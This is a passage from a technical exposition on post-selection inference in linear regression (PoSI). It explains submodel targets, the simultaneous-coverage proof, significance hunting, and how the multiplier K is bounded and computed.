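With the submodel coefficient as the target, the bracket disappears. The error in each submodel is then noise, and the joint distribution of the errors over all the submodels is known apart from the scale σ. One can therefore calculate how large the largest error is likely to be without knowing any slope, and Berk and colleagues use that bound to widen the interval. The exact distribution of the selected estimate is still unknown, because the chance of selecting each submodel depends on the slopes, but the interval does not require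 it.

In *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection*, Leeb, Pötscher and Karl Ewald calculated how much coverage depends on the target. They used two predictors with a correlation of 0.9, one always in the model and the other kept or dropped by AIC. The table gives the lowest coverage of 95% intervals for the predictor that always stays. The widened interval is usually called "PoSI", for post-selection inference.

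| Interval | Target: slope in the selected model | Target: slope in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| PoSI | 0.96 | 0.62 |

The PoSI interval achieves its guaranteed coverage for the submodel coefficient, the target it is built for, but falls far short for the full-model coefficient. The ordinary interval covers the submodel coefficient surprisingly well, but this case is favorable because the predictor of interest did not have to pass any test to enter the model and the analyst chose between only two models. In the simulation by Lukacs and colleagues, the ordinary intervals had 42% coverage, and changing the target would not have improved it because the submodel and full-model coefficients were all zero.

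The theorem is also limited to the least-squares slope from the selected model. Some other estimators of a full-model coefficient use selection and still allow valid intervals, including some that adjust for many control variables with flexible learners. Statisticians have also constructed valid intervals for full-model coefficients directly from post-selection estimates. According to *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* (2018), these intervals are rather wide compared with the standard interval from the full model. An analyst who wants a full-model coefficient and has enough data to fit the full model usually does better to fit it without selection.

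### Objections to the submodel target

*On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* says that at least one of its authors finds the merits of the submodel target debatable. The meaning of a coefficient depends on the selected model, and therefore on the data. AIC, BIC and the lasso can lead to different targets on the same data. Two analysts studying the gadget data could both be right even if their intervals for age do not overlap, with one around +1 and the other around −3.

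The best reply is that regression coefficients already work this way. Textbooks teach that a slope is a comparison with the other predictors held fixed, so a reader always needs to know which predictors those are. The two analysts disagree only if someone leaves out the phrase "at the same income". The reply is weaker when the analysts began with the same question about age, because their data then determined which question each one answered, and a reader who sees only one report may not notice.

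Bachoc, Leeb and Pötscher (2014), in *Valid confidence intervals for post-model-selection predictors*, object that if the full model is correct and there are enough observations to fit it, there is little reason to target the submodel's coefficients instead of the full model's. The submodel target makes more sense when no linear model is correct or there are too many predictors to fit the full model. But the usual noise estimate comes from the full model's residuals and relies on that model being correct. If there are as many linearly independent predictors as observations, the full model fits the data perfectly, so its residuals are all zero and cannot be used to estimate the noise.

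An analyst could estimate the noise from separate data for which a correct model is known, but Bachoc and colleagues ask why anyone would trust a model for one part of the data and not for the other. A larger correct model would also supply the estimate, but then it would be odd to select only among submodels of a smaller, incorrect one. Repeated measurements under identical conditions avoid the difficulty because their spread estimates the noise without any model of the mean, but few observational data sets include them. The difficulty of estimating the noise is a strong objection to the exact guarantee but a weaker one to the target itself, which does not depend on how one estimates the noise.

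### Targets for prediction

Bachoc and colleagues argue that the submodel approach is more natural for predictions than for slopes. Let $x_0$ be the predictor values of a new case, and let $x_0[M]$ be the values of only the predictors in $M$. If the data select the submodel $\hat M$, its prediction is $x_0[\hat M]^{T}\hat\beta_{\hat M}$. The target is the same expression with the submodel coefficients in place of their estimates. The target depends on which submodel is selected, but it is always a prediction of the same response, such as the value of a particular house.

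If the full model is correct and all of $x_0$ is known, the full-model prediction $x_0^{T}\beta$ has a smaller average squared error than the submodel prediction and is the better target. But people often select a model to avoid measuring every variable. A hospital may want a prognosis for future patients without giving them an invasive test. It cannot compute the full-model prediction for a patient who has not had the test, so the submodel prediction is a sensible target even if the full model is correct. In the gadget example, a shop that knows its customers' ages but not their incomes should use the slope of +1.

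The submodel coefficients $\beta_M$ depend on the predictor values in the data, as the slopes of 4 and 2 for the same curve showed. Bachoc and colleagues call the prediction based on them the design-dependent target. It has the smallest average squared error, among predictions that use only M, for new cases that resemble the observed ones row for row. For new cases from the wider population, they define a design-independent target that uses the coefficients

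$$\beta^{\star}_M = \arg\min_{\gamma}\ E\big[(y_0 - x_0[M]^{T}\gamma)^2\big],$$

where $y_0$ is the response of the new case and the average runs over the population that also supplied the observed rows. These coefficients depend on the submodel but not on which rows happened to be in the sample.

The widened intervals cover the design-dependent target with probability at least 95% under any selection rule. For a large class of selection rules, they also cover the design-independent target with probability at least 95% in the limit of large samples, and simulations at moderate sample sizes were consistent with this.

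The width of these intervals depends on the new case's values for predictors that the selected submodel does not use, because the guarantee has to hold for every submodel the analyst might have selected, and some of those do use them. If the hospital never measures these values, Bachoc and colleagues take the widest interval over all possible values, which in their simulations made the intervals only moderately wider. The interval is for what the submodel would predict if it were fitted to data without noise. The patient's actual outcome also varies around its own mean, so an interval meant to contain that outcome would have to be wider.

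## Why protecting every submodel protects any choice

For a given table of predictors, every submodel coefficient has a fixed value. Before seeing any responses, an analyst can therefore list every target that might be reported. For age and income, the list has four entries. Berk and colleagues widen the intervals until, in 95% of samples, every target on the list lies inside its interval. In those samples, the intervals are all correct for any submodel the analyst picks.

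### Assumptions and the interval

The predictor values are fixed, and the responses are

$$Y = \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise is normal and independent with equal variance, as in the textbook model, but the mean vector μ can be anything, so even the full model can be wrong. There can be more predictors than observations, but within a submodel no predictor can be an exact linear combination of the others, because least squares would then have no unique solution.

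The method also needs an estimate $\hat\sigma$ of the noise level that is independent of all the estimated slopes. Like an ordinary residual variance, its square must be distributed as $\sigma^2$ times a chi-squared variable divided by its degrees of freedom r. Berk and colleagues admit that assuming normal noise with equal variance is as questionable as assuming a correct linear model. They did so because it makes exact results possible, and later work relaxes the assumption.

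With this one estimate, the t-ratio of any submodel coefficient is

$$t_{j\cdot M} = \frac{\hat\beta_{j\cdot M}-\beta_{j\cdot M}}{\hat\sigma/\|\tilde x_{j\cdot M}\|} = \frac{\tilde x_{j\cdot M}^{T}(Y-\mu)}{\hat\sigma\,\|\tilde x_{j\cdot M}\|}.$$

The true slopes do not appear in the second form, and σ cancels because both Y − μ and $\hat\sigma$ are proportional to it. The joint distribution of all the t-ratios therefore depends only on the predictor values and r, both of which the analyst knows.

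The interval for predictor j in submodel M is

$$\hat\beta_{j\cdot M} \pm K\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\|\tilde x_{j\cdot M}\|},$$

and it contains its target exactly when $|t_{j\cdot M}| \le K$. For a submodel named in advance, K would be the usual t quantile, about 1.96 in large samples. The PoSI constant is the smallest K for which

$$P\Big(\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\,\max_{j\in M}|t_{j\cdot M}| \le K\Big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

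where $\mathcal M$ is the model universe and α is the permitted error, such as 5%. K depends on the predictor values, the universe, α and r. It does not depend on the selection rule, so the analyst can compute it before collecting any responses.

### The proof

Let $\hat M$ be the submodel that some selection rule picks. For every possible set of responses,

$$\max_{j\in \hat M}|t_{j\cdot \hat M}| \;\le\; \max_{M\in\mathcal M}\,\max_{j\in M}|t_{j\cdot M}|,$$

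because $\hat M$ is one of the submodels over which the right-hand side takes its maximum. Berk and colleagues call this the "significant triviality bound". By the choice of K, the right-hand side is at most K in at least 95% of samples. In each of those samples the left-hand side is at most K too, so every interval in the selected submodel contains its target. Therefore, for every selection rule,

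$$P\big(\beta_{j\cdot\hat M} \text{ lies in its interval for all } j\in\hat M\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

For example, K is about 2.38 for two predictors with a correlation of 0.8 when the noise level is known. The table gives the four t-ratios in two possible samples. An analyst could not compute these ratios because they depend on the true slopes.

| Coefficient | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
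| First predictor, alone | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Second predictor, alone | −0.18 | 0.52 |
| First predictor, adjusted for the second | 2.24 | 2.64 |
| Second predictor, adjusted for the first | −1.90 | −1.80 |

In sample A, the ordinary interval with multiplier 1.96 misses only for the first predictor in the model with both, so the analyst reports a wrong interval only if they keep both predictors. With multiplier 2.38, all four intervals are correct, whichever model the analyst chooses. In sample B, one ratio exceeds 2.38, and an analyst who keeps both predictors will report an interval that misses. Only 5% of samples have any ratio beyond K, so no way of choosing a model can produce wrong intervals in more than 5% of samples.

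A milder correction would widen the intervals just enough that, within each submodel taken separately, they are all correct at once 95% of the time. An analyst who selects three predictors and applies a Bonferroni correction for three is doing this. *Inference post region selection* (2025) explains that this is not enough, because the selection rule may tend to pick the submodels in which an interval misses.

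### Why nothing weaker would do

A guarantee that holds for every selection rule also requires simultaneous coverage over the whole universe of submodels. Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* by considering a worst-case rule. In each sample, the rule picks a submodel with an interval that misses its target, if there is one. The reported intervals are then all correct only in samples where no interval in any submodel misses. Coverage of 95% under this rule therefore requires all the intervals to be correct together in 95% of samples.

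No analyst could follow the hostile rule, because it requires knowing the true slopes. It is still a selection rule in the mathematical sense, so a guarantee for all selection rules has to cover it.

The argument works for any fixed list of models, because it only compares sets of samples and uses nothing about regression. *Valid post-selection inference for penalized G-estimation* (2025) reuses it for a method of estimating treatment effects. Linear regression adds a K that the analyst can calculate without knowing the truth.

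### Tests and p-values

The same constant gives valid significance tests. Let $t^{(0)}_{j\cdot M}$ be the estimate divided by its standard error. When a coefficient is truly zero, this is the same number as its t-ratio, so

$$P\big(\text{some } j\in\hat M \text{ has } \beta_{j\cdot\hat M}=0 \text{ and } |t^{(0)}_{j\cdot\hat M}|>K\big)\le\alpha .$$

In at least 95% of samples, then, every slope in the selected submodel that passes the stricter test really is nonzero.

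Berk and colleagues also define an adjusted p-value, the probability that the largest ratio over all submodels would reach the observed value if no predictor were related to the response. In the two-predictor example, a ratio of 2.3 has an ordinary p-value of 0.021 and an adjusted one of 0.061. The adjustment is too strict for every coefficient except the most significant one, because it treats each ratio as if it were the maximum. A stepwise refinement would be less strict but might take too much computing.

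### What the guarantee covers

Because the inequality holds in every sample, it does not matter how the analyst arrived at the submodel. An analyst can run the lasso, dislike the result, try stepwise regression, drop a variable after looking at a residual plot and then start again. Kuchibhotla and colleagues point out that the intervals are valid in every submodel the analyst tries, satisfactory or not, so a report can include several. The intervals also remain valid when the selection procedure is random, as when cross-validation divides the data at random. Bachoc and colleagues add that the selection rule may use a different noise estimate from the one that sets the width of the intervals.

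The guarantee applies to all the selected coefficients together. A separate guarantee for one named predictor is hard even to formulate if the analyst may drop it, because a dropped predictor has no coefficient and the method gives no interval for it. For example, if age enters the model in only 60% of samples, the probability that age is selected and its interval is correct cannot exceed 60%, however wide the interval.

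The submodel must also come from the universe that the analyst fixed beforehand. Suppose an analyst of the Boston data sees a pattern in a plot and wants to add the product of two predictors. The 13 predictors have 78 pairwise products. The guarantee holds only if the universe contained the added product from the start, and K then has to allow for up to 91 columns. The analyst also loses the guarantee by removing outliers or taking the logarithm of the response because of what the data showed, since the method deals only with the choice of predictors.

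The 95% is also an average over everything the analyst might have selected:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_{M\in\mathcal M} P(\text{correct}\mid \hat M = M)\,P(\hat M = M).$$

Coverage can average 95% and still be very low for submodels that are rarely selected. Suppose neither of the two predictors is related to the response. The analyst reports the model with both, unless one predictor on its own has a test ratio beyond K, in which case the analyst reports that predictor alone. The interval in a one-predictor report then always excludes zero, the true value, so conditional coverage for the one-predictor submodels is zero. Such reports occur in fewer than 5% of samples, and the overall guarantee still holds.

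### Where the noise estimate comes from

Standard software computes a standard error from the residuals of whichever model the analyst fits. Multiplying that number by K does not give a PoSI interval. The average value of a submodel's residual variance is

$$E[\hat\sigma_M^2] = \sigma^2 + \frac{\|\mu - X_M\beta_M\|^2}{n-|M|},$$

where |M| is the number of predictors in M. The second term is the part of the mean that the submodel cannot reproduce, and its size is unknown. With such estimates in the denominators, the distribution of the largest t-ratio would depend on μ, and the analyst could no longer calculate K from the predictors.

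Selecting for good fit has the opposite effect, and Berk and colleagues note that little useful is known about the distribution of the residual variance after selection. According to García Rasines (2023), in *Selective Inference*, the submodel's own residual variance can still be used in large samples with a fixed number of predictors, because it is generally too high.

The usual estimate $\hat\sigma$, from the full model, meets the independence requirement because the full model's residuals are uncorrelated with every estimated slope in every submodel, and for normal data this makes them independent. If the full model is wrong, the part of the mean that it misses inflates $\hat\sigma$. The intervals then tend to be too wide, but their coverage does not fall below 95%, provided that there are more observations than predictors.

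As mentioned earlier, the analyst can also estimate the noise from repeated measurements, separate data or a larger correct model. Three measurements at each of 20 settings, for example, give an estimate with 40 degrees of freedom. Berk and colleagues add the options of reserving a random part of the same data for this estimate, or borrowing from methods for estimating smooth curves, which do not require the mean to be linear in the predictors.

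### Is the protection excessive?

For a particular selection rule, a constant smaller than K could, in principle, be enough. *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* notes that PoSI intervals may be "overly conservative" for such a rule. In its example with two predictors and a choice between two models by AIC, the ordinary interval was up to about 10% shorter than the shortest valid one, while the PoSI interval was up to about 15% longer.

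The same paper includes a larger simulation with 30 observations and 10 predictors, in which AIC, BIC or the lasso selected the submodel. One predictor was always in the model, and the target was its slope in the selected submodel. In a search of 10,000 settings for unfavorable slopes, the lowest coverage of nominal 95% intervals was 99% or more for PoSI and between 81% and 95% for ordinary intervals. Ordinary intervals did best after the lasso, which in this simulation picked the same one-predictor model in most samples, so its choice depended little on the data.

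Ordinary intervals do much worse when no predictor is protected and none is related to the response. García Rasines simulated 30 observations with 10 correlated predictors, selected a submodel by the lasso, and used 95% intervals.

| Interval | No real effects | Four real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.6% | 93.4% |
| PoSI | 97.6% | 99.5% |

PoSI intervals cover the true value more often than they need to in both columns. Ordinary intervals are nearly adequate in one column and useless in the other, and an analyst does not know which column applies. *Uniformly valid confidence intervals post-model-selection* (2016) reports a similar tradeoff in simulations of a more general version of the method, where ordinary intervals were about half as wide as PoSI intervals but their coverage fell as low as 68% instead of the intended 90%.

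Berk and colleagues reply that one selection rule does need the whole of K. They call it SPAR, for "single predictor adjusted regression", and it is plain significance hunting. The analyst computes the test ratio of every predictor in every submodel and reports the submodel that contains the largest:

$$\hat M_{\text{SPAR}} = \arg\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\,\max_{j\in M}|t^{(0)}_{j\cdot M}| .$$

If no predictor is related to the response, every test ratio equals the corresponding t-ratio. The selected submodel then always contains the largest t-ratio, so the inequality in the proof becomes an equality and coverage is exactly 95%. Any constant smaller than K would give lower coverage. In the two-predictor example, a significance hunter using ordinary intervals would have 87% coverage. When some effects are real, the submodel with the largest test ratio may not contain the largest t-ratio, so coverage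 can be higher.

Unlike the hostile rule, SPAR is a procedure an analyst can carry out. *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* calls it "statistically inane" because it ignores how well the submodel fits. That is fair, but people who want a striking effect do not always care about fit, and an analyst who tries many sets of control variables and keeps the most impressive result is doing something close to SPAR. García Rasines advises against choosing a model this way and values protection against it as a guarantee against bad practice.

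Berk and colleagues also reply that applied work probably involves more peeking at the data than published articles report, and they doubt that it is wise to seek ever-shorter intervals that are valid only under tightly controlled conditions. They link unreported selection to the many published findings that other researchers could not reproduce.

The argument for protecting every submodel is good for a reader who sees only the final model, because no smaller constant is defensible when the selection rule is unknown. It is weaker as a remedy for peeking in general, since analysts who peek may also drop outliers or transform the response, which PoSI does not cover. It has little force for an analyst who wrote down a selection algorithm and followed it. Berk and colleagues list methods for specific selection procedures as desirable future work.

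*Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) corrects only for the targets that the analyst could plausibly have selected, given the observed data. The correction is small when one submodel scores far better than the others, and the method becomes ordinary simultaneous inference when any submodel could plausibly have been selected. The correction depends on the selection criterion, so the method cannot be used when the selection process is undocumented.

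### Smaller universes

An analyst can also reduce K by considering fewer submodels, because the maximum over a subset of the t-ratios cannot exceed the maximum over all of them. The restriction must not depend on the responses. The table shows how some restrictions affect the 13 Boston predictors, excluding the intercept.

| Universe | Submodels | Coefficients to protect |
|---|---|---|
| All nonempty submodels | 8,191 | 53,248 |
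| Submodels that include nitrogen oxide | 4,096 | 28,672 |
| At most three predictors | 377 | 1,027 |
| Predictors added one at a time in a fixed order | 13 | 91 |

The last row is a nested universe. It arises when an analyst fits a polynomial and uses the data to choose the degree, since a cubic contains the quadratic and the quadratic contains the straight line. In designed experiments, analysts often allow an interaction between two factors only if the model also contains both factors.

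Limiting model size makes the method usable in some problems with more predictors than observations, provided that a separate noise estimate is available, and keeps the calculation manageable when p is large. But the analyst has to respect the limit. If an analyst declares a maximum of three predictors and then reports four because the fourth looked important, the reported model is outside the universe of models that the guarantee covers.

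The analyst can shorten the list further by ruling out coefficients that the data could hardly estimate. For a predictor centered at zero, the variance inflation factor $\|x_j\|^2/\|\tilde x_{j\cdot M}\|^2$ is the factor by which the other predictors in the submodel multiply the variance of its estimated slope. An analyst might decide to give no interval when it exceeds 10, which means that the other predictors explain more than 90% of the predictor's variation. The factor does not depend on the responses, so this screening does not affect validity.

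### One predictor of interest

Many regressions are about a single predictor, and the others serve only as controls. An analyst of the Boston data might want the slope for nitrogen oxide and be willing to choose the controls by looking at the data. Berk and colleagues call this case PoSI1. The analyst names the predictor j in advance, keeps it in every candidate submodel, and uses the smallest constant $K_j$ for which

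$$P\Big(\max_{M\in\mathcal M:\,j\in M}|t_{j\cdot M}|\le K_j\Big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The proof is the same as before, with one coefficient per submodel. For nitrogen oxide there are 4,096 coefficients to protect instead of 53,248. $K_j$ is never larger than K, and in the two-predictor example it is about 2.20 instead of 2.38.

PoSI1 guarantees coverage only for the slope of the named predictor in the selected submodel, so $K_j$ does not give valid intervals for the slopes of the controls. The analyst must name the predictor before seeing which one looks strongest. Applying PoSI1 to several predictors in turn does not guarantee simultaneous coverage of their slopes.

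For PoSI1, significance hunting means searching for the set of controls that makes the predictor of interest look most significant. Berk and colleagues consider this a potentially realistic description of some data analyses. No constant smaller than $K_j$ would guarantee coverage under this rule, but $K_j$ is larger than necessary after AIC, BIC or the lasso. With these methods, the lowest coverage of the PoSI1 intervals was between 98% and 100% in the simulation with 30 observations and 10 predictors.

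## How wide the intervals become and how K is computed

If both use the same noise estimate, a PoSI interval differs from an ordinary one only in its multiplier, so in large samples it is K/1.96 times as wide. For the 13 Boston predictors, K is about 3.59, which makes every interval 83% wider. K depends on how the predictors are correlated as well as how many there are, so twenty predictors can have a smaller K than thirteen. Except in special cases, there is no formula for K.

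### Every coefficient is a direction

The noise in n observations is a vector with n entries. It affects the estimated slopes in every submodel only through its projection onto the space the predictors span. That space has dimension d, the number of linearly independent predictors, which is p unless some predictors are exact linear combinations of others. In an orthonormal basis for the space, the projection divided by σ is a vector Z of d independent standard normal variables.

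Dividing the adjusted predictor $\tilde x_{j\cdot M}$ by its length leaves a vector of length one, which marks a direction in the same space. Call it $u_{j\cdot M}$. When the noise level is known, the t-ratio is

$$t_{j\cdot M} = u_{j\cdot M}^{T} Z ,$$

the distance that Z extends along that direction. K is therefore the smallest number for which, with probability 95%, Z extends no further than K along any direction on the list. When the analyst has to estimate σ, the error in the estimate makes K somewhat larger.

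The condition for one direction keeps Z between two parallel planes, one on each side of the origin at distance K. All the conditions together keep Z inside a solid with flat faces, which Berk and colleagues call the PoSI polytope. Enlarging K enlarges the polytope without changing its shape, and the right K is the one for which the polytope contains Z 95% of the time.

A ball of radius K touches every face of the polytope from the inside. Henry Scheffé had already worked out in the 1950s how large such a ball must be to contain Z 95% of the time. The Scheffé constant is its radius,

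$$K_{\text{Sch}} = \sqrt{d\,F_{d,r,0.95}},$$

where $F_{d,r,0.95}$ is the 95% quantile of the F-distribution with d and r degrees of freedom, and r belongs to the noise estimate. It protects every linear combination of the predictors, which means infinitely many directions. The polytope contains the ball, so K is never larger than $K_{\text{Sch}}$.

Orthogonal predictors also have the smallest K of any set with the same d, as long as the universe contains a full sequence of nested submodels. If we put the predictors in any order and adjust each one for those before it, the resulting directions are perpendicular to one another, so their planes form a cube. The polytope must fit inside this cube, and it fills the cube only if the predictors are orthogonal, since adjustment then changes nothing and the list contains no other directions. With p predictors there are p! orderings, and the polytope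 is the overlap of up to p! cubes.

### Two predictors

With two predictors and a known noise level, Z is a point in the plane and the polytope is a polygon. If the analyst chooses one slope before seeing the data, only one direction matters, so K is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

If the predictors are orthogonal, there are two perpendicular directions and the polygon is a square. The two t-ratios are independent, so K solves

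$$\big(2\Phi(K)-1\big)^2 = 0.95,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The solution is 2.24.

Two correlated predictors give four directions: each predictor alone, and each predictor adjusted for the other. The angle θ between the predictors satisfies cos θ = c, where c is their correlation. The first predictor is perpendicular to the second adjusted for the first, and these two directions define a square. The second predictor and the first adjusted for the second define another square, rotated by θ. The polygon is the overlap of the two squares. At a correlation of 0.71, θ is 45 degrees and the polygon is a regular octagon.

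To find K for the octagon, split Z into its length R and its direction. The length exceeds r with probability $e^{-r^2/2}$, whatever the direction. If Z points at an angle φ from the nearest of the four lines, it leaves the octagon when R cos φ exceeds K. The angle φ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 22.5 degrees, so K solves

$$\frac{8}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/8} e^{-K^2/(2\cos^2\varphi)}\,d\varphi = 0.05 ,$$

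which gives 2.39. For the Scheffé circle some direction always points exactly at Z, so φ is zero, the equation becomes $e^{-K^2/2}=0.05$, and the answer is 2.45.

| Protection for two predictors | Multiplier | Width relative to 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| One slope named in advance | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| All submodels, orthogonal predictors | 2.24 | 1.14 |
| All submodels, correlation 0.71 | 2.39 | 1.22 |
| Every linear combination (Scheffé) | 2.45 | 1.25 |
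| Bonferroni for four slopes | 2.50 | 1.27 |

Bonferroni does worse than Scheffé here, although it protects four slopes and Scheffé protects infinitely many, because it ignores how much the t-ratios overlap.

K is largest at a correlation of 0.71. It is 2.37 at correlations of 0.5 and 0.87, 2.33 at 0.95, and falls back to 2.24 as the correlation approaches 1. It falls because two nearly identical predictors point in nearly the same direction, and so do their adjusted versions, which leaves only two distinct directions, perpendicular to each other. In a 2012 draft of their paper, Berk and colleagues found the same rise and fall in larger sets of equally correlated predictors, at least up to ten. High correlation still makes the intervals for adjusted slopes very wide, but through the standard error rather than through K.

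### How K grows with the number of predictors

Berk and colleagues derived several limits for K as p grows, assuming that the noise level is known and that the universe contains all submodels. The limits keep only the fastest-growing term, so they describe the growth of K well but approximate it poorly for small p, where the other terms still matter.

For orthogonal predictors, K grows like $\sqrt{2\ln p}$ because there are only p distinct t-ratios, they are independent, and the largest of p independent normal numbers grows at this rate. With 20 orthogonal predictors, the formula gives 2.45, while the exact 95% constant is 3.02.

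If every pair of predictors has the same correlation, K grows no faster than $2\sqrt{2\log p}$. Each predictor can be written as a part common to all predictors plus a part of its own. When the common part dominates, adjusting a predictor for some of the others removes it and leaves the predictor's own part minus the average of theirs. The t-ratio is then roughly one normal variable minus the average of several others. Someone searching for a significant result can choose a predictor whose noise is extreme in one direction and controls whose noise is extreme in the other, and each choice can add as much as $\sqrt{2\log p}$ to the t-ratio.

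K can be much larger than this. Berk and colleagues constructed a design with p − 1 orthogonal controls and one predictor of interest that has the same correlation c with each control, where c is so close to its maximum of $1/\sqrt{p-1}$ that the controls together almost reproduce the predictor. Adjusting the predictor for some of the controls removes their share of it. The t-ratio is then the sum of the noise terms that belong to the omitted controls, divided by the square root of their number. A significance hunter omits the controls whose noise terms exceed some threshold t, and the resulting t-ratio is about

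$$\sqrt{p}\;\frac{\varphi(t)}{\sqrt{1-\Phi(t)}},$$

where φ is now the height of the normal curve. The best threshold is about 0.61, which omits 27% of the controls, and the t-ratio is then $0.6363\sqrt p$. This is the PoSI1 constant for the predictor of interest. Protecting a single slope can therefore cost almost two thirds of the Scheffé constant, which grows like $\sqrt p$.

No design reaches the full Scheffé rate, because the list of directions is finite. For large p the length of Z is close to $\sqrt p$, and along a line at an angle φ from it, Z extends $\sqrt p\cos\varphi$. The share of all directions that lie within φ of a given line shrinks roughly like $(\sin\varphi)^{p-1}$. With $p\,2^{p-1}$ lines on the list, the share within φ of any of them is at most about

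$$p\,(2\sin\varphi)^{p-1},$$

which vanishes for large p if sin φ is below one half. So Z is nearly always at least 30 degrees from every direction on the list. Since cos 30° is 0.866, K cannot grow faster than $0.866\sqrt p$.

| Leading term of K | p = 100 | p = 1,000 | p = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal predictors, $\sqrt{2\log p}$ | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Equally correlated, at most $2\sqrt{2\log p}$ | 6.1 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
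| Constructed design, $0.6363\sqrt p$ | 6.4 | 20.1 | 63.6 |
| Limit for any design, $0.866\sqrt p$ | 8.7 | 27.4 | 86.6 |
| Scheffé, $\sqrt p$ | 10.0 | 31.6 | 100.0 |

The limit of 0.866 depends only on the number of directions, not on how they are arranged. Lists of directions drawn at random reach it, but Berk and colleagues did not know whether the directions of any regression do. They had indications that some designs exceed 0.78, and left the largest possible value as an open problem. For a particular data set, $0.866\sqrt p$ can be too small a multiplier. With 13 predictors it is 3.12, but the Boston data require 3.59.

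### Small submodels and nearly orthogonal predictors

The number of directions falls sharply if the analyst commits in advance to submodels with at most m predictors. With 50 predictors there are about 28 million billion coefficients over all submodels, but only 11.6 million in submodels of up to five. Zhang (2013), in *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection*, extended the counting argument to this case. The number of directions is at most about $(6p/m)^m$, and K then grows no faster than a multiple of

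$$\sqrt{m\log(p/m)} .$$

For a fixed m, this is of the same order as $\sqrt{\log p}$, the rate for orthogonal predictors, however the predictors are correlated. The design that pushed K up to $0.6363\sqrt p$ no longer does so under such a limit, because the significance hunter needs a model that includes most of the controls.

The counting bound does not depend on the correlations between predictors, although K should be close to its floor when the predictors are nearly orthogonal. Bachoc, Blanchard and Neuvial (2018), in *On the Post Selection Inference constant under Restricted Isometry Properties*, gave a bound that takes this into account, using a number δ to measure how far the predictors are from orthogonal. If a set of predictors is orthogonal, the eigenvalues of its correlation matrix are all 1. δ is the largest distance of any eigenvalue from 1 across all sets of at most s predictors.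 For two predictors, it is the size of their correlation. A restricted isometry property is a condition that δ is small.

When δ is small, adjusting a predictor for up to s − 1 others barely turns it. Its direction equals the unadjusted direction plus a correction of length at most $2\delta\sqrt{1+\delta}/(1-\delta)$. The largest t-ratio is then at most the largest over the p unadjusted directions plus a small multiple of the largest over all the corrections, and its average satisfies

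$$E\big[\max|t_{j\cdot M}|\big] \le \sqrt{2\log(2p)} + 2\delta\,\frac{\sqrt{1+\delta}}{1-\delta}\,\sqrt{2s\log(6p/s)} .$$

When δ = 0, only the orthogonal term is left. If the predictor values are random and independent, δ shrinks as the sample grows, so K for a fixed s and p falls towards the orthogonal value. Bachoc and colleagues also constructed designs in which K is as large as the bound up to a constant factor, so for most combinations of s, δ and p the bound's rate is the best possible.

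The bound helps little at moderate sizes. When the noise level is known, K is at most the bound on the average plus 1.96. For 50 predictors and submodels of up to five, this limit on K is 5.7 at δ = 0.05, just under the Bonferroni value of 5.9, and 6.5 at δ = 0.1. Few observational data sets have predictors whose correlations are all below 0.05. The authors regard the result as mainly theoretical.

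### Computing K by simulation

For a particular table of predictors, the analyst can compute K directly to good accuracy, without any bound:

1. List every submodel in the universe. For each predictor in it, compute the adjusted predictor and scale it to length one.
2. Draw a random normal vector Z with d entries.
3. Compute how far Z extends along each direction on the list, and keep the largest distance.
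4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. K is the value that 95% of the largest distances do not exceed.

The simulation needs fewer draws if it handles the length and direction of Z separately, as in the octagon. Let U be a random unit vector and C(U) the largest absolute value of $u_{j\cdot M}^{T}U$ over the list. For each simulated U, the probability that Z stays within K is the probability that its length is at most K/C(U), which follows from the chi-squared distribution. K is found by averaging these probabilities over the simulated U and setting the average equal to the confidence level. The same draws can be used for any level.

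The R package PoSI (Buja and Zhang, 2020, *Valid Post-Selection Inference for Linear LS Regression*) computes K, using 1,000 simulated random directions by default. Its manual, R Documentation's *Valid Post-Selection Inference for Linear LS Models*, includes several worked examples. Apart from the Boston data, the predictors in the table are independent random numbers, and all the values assume a known noise level.

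| Predictors | Submodels | K | Bonferroni | Scheffé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (Boston) | all | 3.59 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| 20 | all | 3.16 | 5.86 | 5.61 |
| 50 | up to five predictors | 3.55 | 5.87 | 8.22 |
| 84 | exactly four predictors | 3.55 | 5.80 | 10.32 |

The independent predictors are nearly orthogonal, which favors the method by keeping K small. With 20 of them, K is 3.163, only a little above the orthogonal value of 3.02, although the list has more than 10 million directions. Estimating the noise adds little in large samples. With 979 degrees of freedom, it raises K from 3.163 to 3.171.

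Computing time limits how many predictors the method can handle. Each additional predictor slightly more than doubles the number of directions. With 20 predictors there are 10,485,760 directions, and the calculation took 13 minutes on an ordinary computer in 2015. At the same speed, 30 predictors would take about two weeks and 40 about 50 years. Berk and colleagues put the limit at 20 predictors or slightly more, and faster machines raise it by only a few. An approach that works from the correlations between all the t-ratios can handle far fewer, because 20 predictors would require a table with about 110 trillion entries. Using standard software of this kind, Berk and colleagues got no further than seven predictors.

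### Upper bounds for larger problems

Any number larger than K also gives valid intervals, so an analyst with too many predictors to compute K can use an upper bound. The Scheffé constant takes one line of code and depends only on d and r. The Bonferroni constant requires only the number of coefficients, so it is the smaller bound when the submodels are small and p is large, as in the last two rows of the table.

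A sharper bound uses both numbers. Let N be the number of directions, and let q(c) be the probability that a random direction has a cosine larger than c, in absolute value, with a given line. If Z has length R, the probability that it extends beyond K along any of the N lines is at most N times q(K/R), and never more than 1. The bound is the smallest K for which

$$E\big[\min\{1,\;N\,q(K/R)\}\big] \le 0.05 .$$

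Capping the probability at 1 for each length keeps the bound below the Scheffé constant, and the sum over lines keeps it below Bonferroni. For 13 predictors and all submodels, the bound is about 4.3, compared with 4.73 for Scheffé and 4.90 for Bonferroni. Computing it requires only standard distributions, and Bachoc and colleagues print R code for it. They also combine it with δ to get a version of their own bound that is usually tighter in their experiments.

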